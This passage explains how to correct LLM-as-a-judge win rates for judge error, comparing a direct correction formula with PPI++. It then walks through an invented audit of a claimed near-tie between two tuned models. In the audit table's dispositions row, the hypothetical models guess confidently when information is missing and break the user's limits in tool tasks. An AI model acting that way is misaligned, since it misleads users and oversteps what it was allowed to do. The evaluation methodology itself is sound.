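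*p* − ½ = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)(π − ½) + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / 2

The factor (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so it measures how much the judge's insensitivity shrinks the true gap. The added term, (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / 2, measures the judge's favouritism.

Both effects can be large. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini had rates of 0.81 and 0.50 on one pair of models. At those rates, the judge would shrink a true gap of 10 points to about 3, then add 15.5 points for the model it favoured. The human votes used as the standard are also noisy, so some of this error probably reflects disagreement among people.

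Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for π:

π = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In another invented case, a judge gives the lightly tuned model a win rate of 49% on 805 prompts. On another 200 prompts, people prefer that model's answer 80 times and the other model's 120 times. The judge agrees with them on 52 of the 80 and 72 of the 120, so *q*₁ is 0.65 and *q*₀ is 0.60. The formula gives (0.49 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.25, or 36%. But dividing by 0.25 magnifies the uncertainty, and the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 67%.

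Another method, PPI++, starts with the 40% win rate from the human labels. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's win rates on the 805 prompts and on the labelled sample. The fraction is smaller for a weaker judge. The estimate stays at about 40%, with an interval from 33% to 46%, so the apparent near-tie was a clear loss for the lightly tuned model. Nearly all the information came from the 200 human labels, which alone would have given an interval from 33% to 47%.

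Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than human evaluation alone using the same number of labels. For this to hold near a tie, a judge with equal error rates in both directions has to agree with people at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval. They prefer their correction because it still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the test set. A tester comparing two particular models can avoid that problem by labelling a random sample of the test prompts, and PPI++ is then the safer choice.

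The labels must cover answers from each model being compared. Fiedler had judges mark two models' mathematics answers when the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. One judge, Mistral Large, produced raw verdicts with a significant difference of 4.6 points. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the difference to 8.9 points, while PPI++ with separate labels for each model reduced it to 0.9, with an interval that included zero. In biology, using the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. A judge may well make different errors on a lightly tuned model's answers than on a fully post-trained model's, so reusing one model's labels for the other is risky.

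*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gets somewhat better estimates when there are very few labels by limiting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, but it can't replace a larger sample.

### One near-tie, audited from start to finish

Suppose a team tunes a base model on 1,000 answers from a commercial chatbot. An LLM judge from the chatbot's developer prefers this "light" model to a chat version of the same base model on 48.5% of 805 prompts. The team reports no significant difference and concludes that the rest of post-training changes only style.

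An auditor sets margins of 5 points for win rates and 3 points for accuracy, then repeats the test with further checks. Each win rate has a 90% interval of about ±2.9 points.

| Check | What the auditor finds | What may still be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The light model again wins 48.5%, with an interval of 45.6% to 51.4%. | The judge's preferences are equivalent within 5 points on these prompts. This doesn't test knowledge, capability or dispositions separately. |
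| **Opponent** | The chat version had only supervised fine-tuning. Against the fully post-trained "full" model, the light model wins 46%. | Equivalence is no longer shown. The judge slightly prefers the full model, for unknown reasons. |
| **Turns** | On follow-up questions, the light model wins 38%. After the auditor replaces 30 training examples with dialogues, it wins 45%. | The smaller gap applies only to single questions. Thirty dialogues closed over half of the gap in conversation, which supports the hypothesis. |
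| **Length** | The full model averages 310 words and the light model 190. When both write about 250 words, the light model wins 48% on single questions. | Length had helped the full model, so it doesn't explain the near-tie. Preferences are again equivalent within 5 points. |
| **Format** | With both sets of answers rewritten in plain prose, the light model wins 45%. The judge picks a sound answer over one with an inserted error 65% of the time. | The light model's style had hidden a difference. The remaining gap could mean serious errors on a third more of the prompts. |
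| **Known answers** | On 1,000 factual questions, the light model scores 71% and the full model 72%, and the interval is within 3 points. On 1,000 maths problems, they score 52% and 74% with one attempt, but 91% and 92% with 64 attempts. | Post-training added little knowledge on the topics tested. It made the model much more reliable at maths but hardly widened the range of problems it could solve. |
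| **Dispositions** | Both models refuse about 97% of plainly harmful requests. When a question lacks a necessary detail, the light model guesses confidently in 46% of runs and the full model in 18%. In tasks with tools, they break the user's limits in 22% and 9% of runs. | Light tuning was enough for ordinary refusals. The full model is better at admitting ignorance and keeping to limits, so the claim that only style changed is false. |

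The team could still defend the narrower claim that post-training beyond 1,000 examples mostly made existing abilities more reliable and changed how the model behaves when it lacks information or has a tempting shortcut.

The auditor would have reported equivalence if they had stopped after the length check, and a difference if they had stopped after the format check. Because the choice of when to stop can determine the conclusion, auditors have to fix the list of checks in advance, along with the margins, and publish every result.
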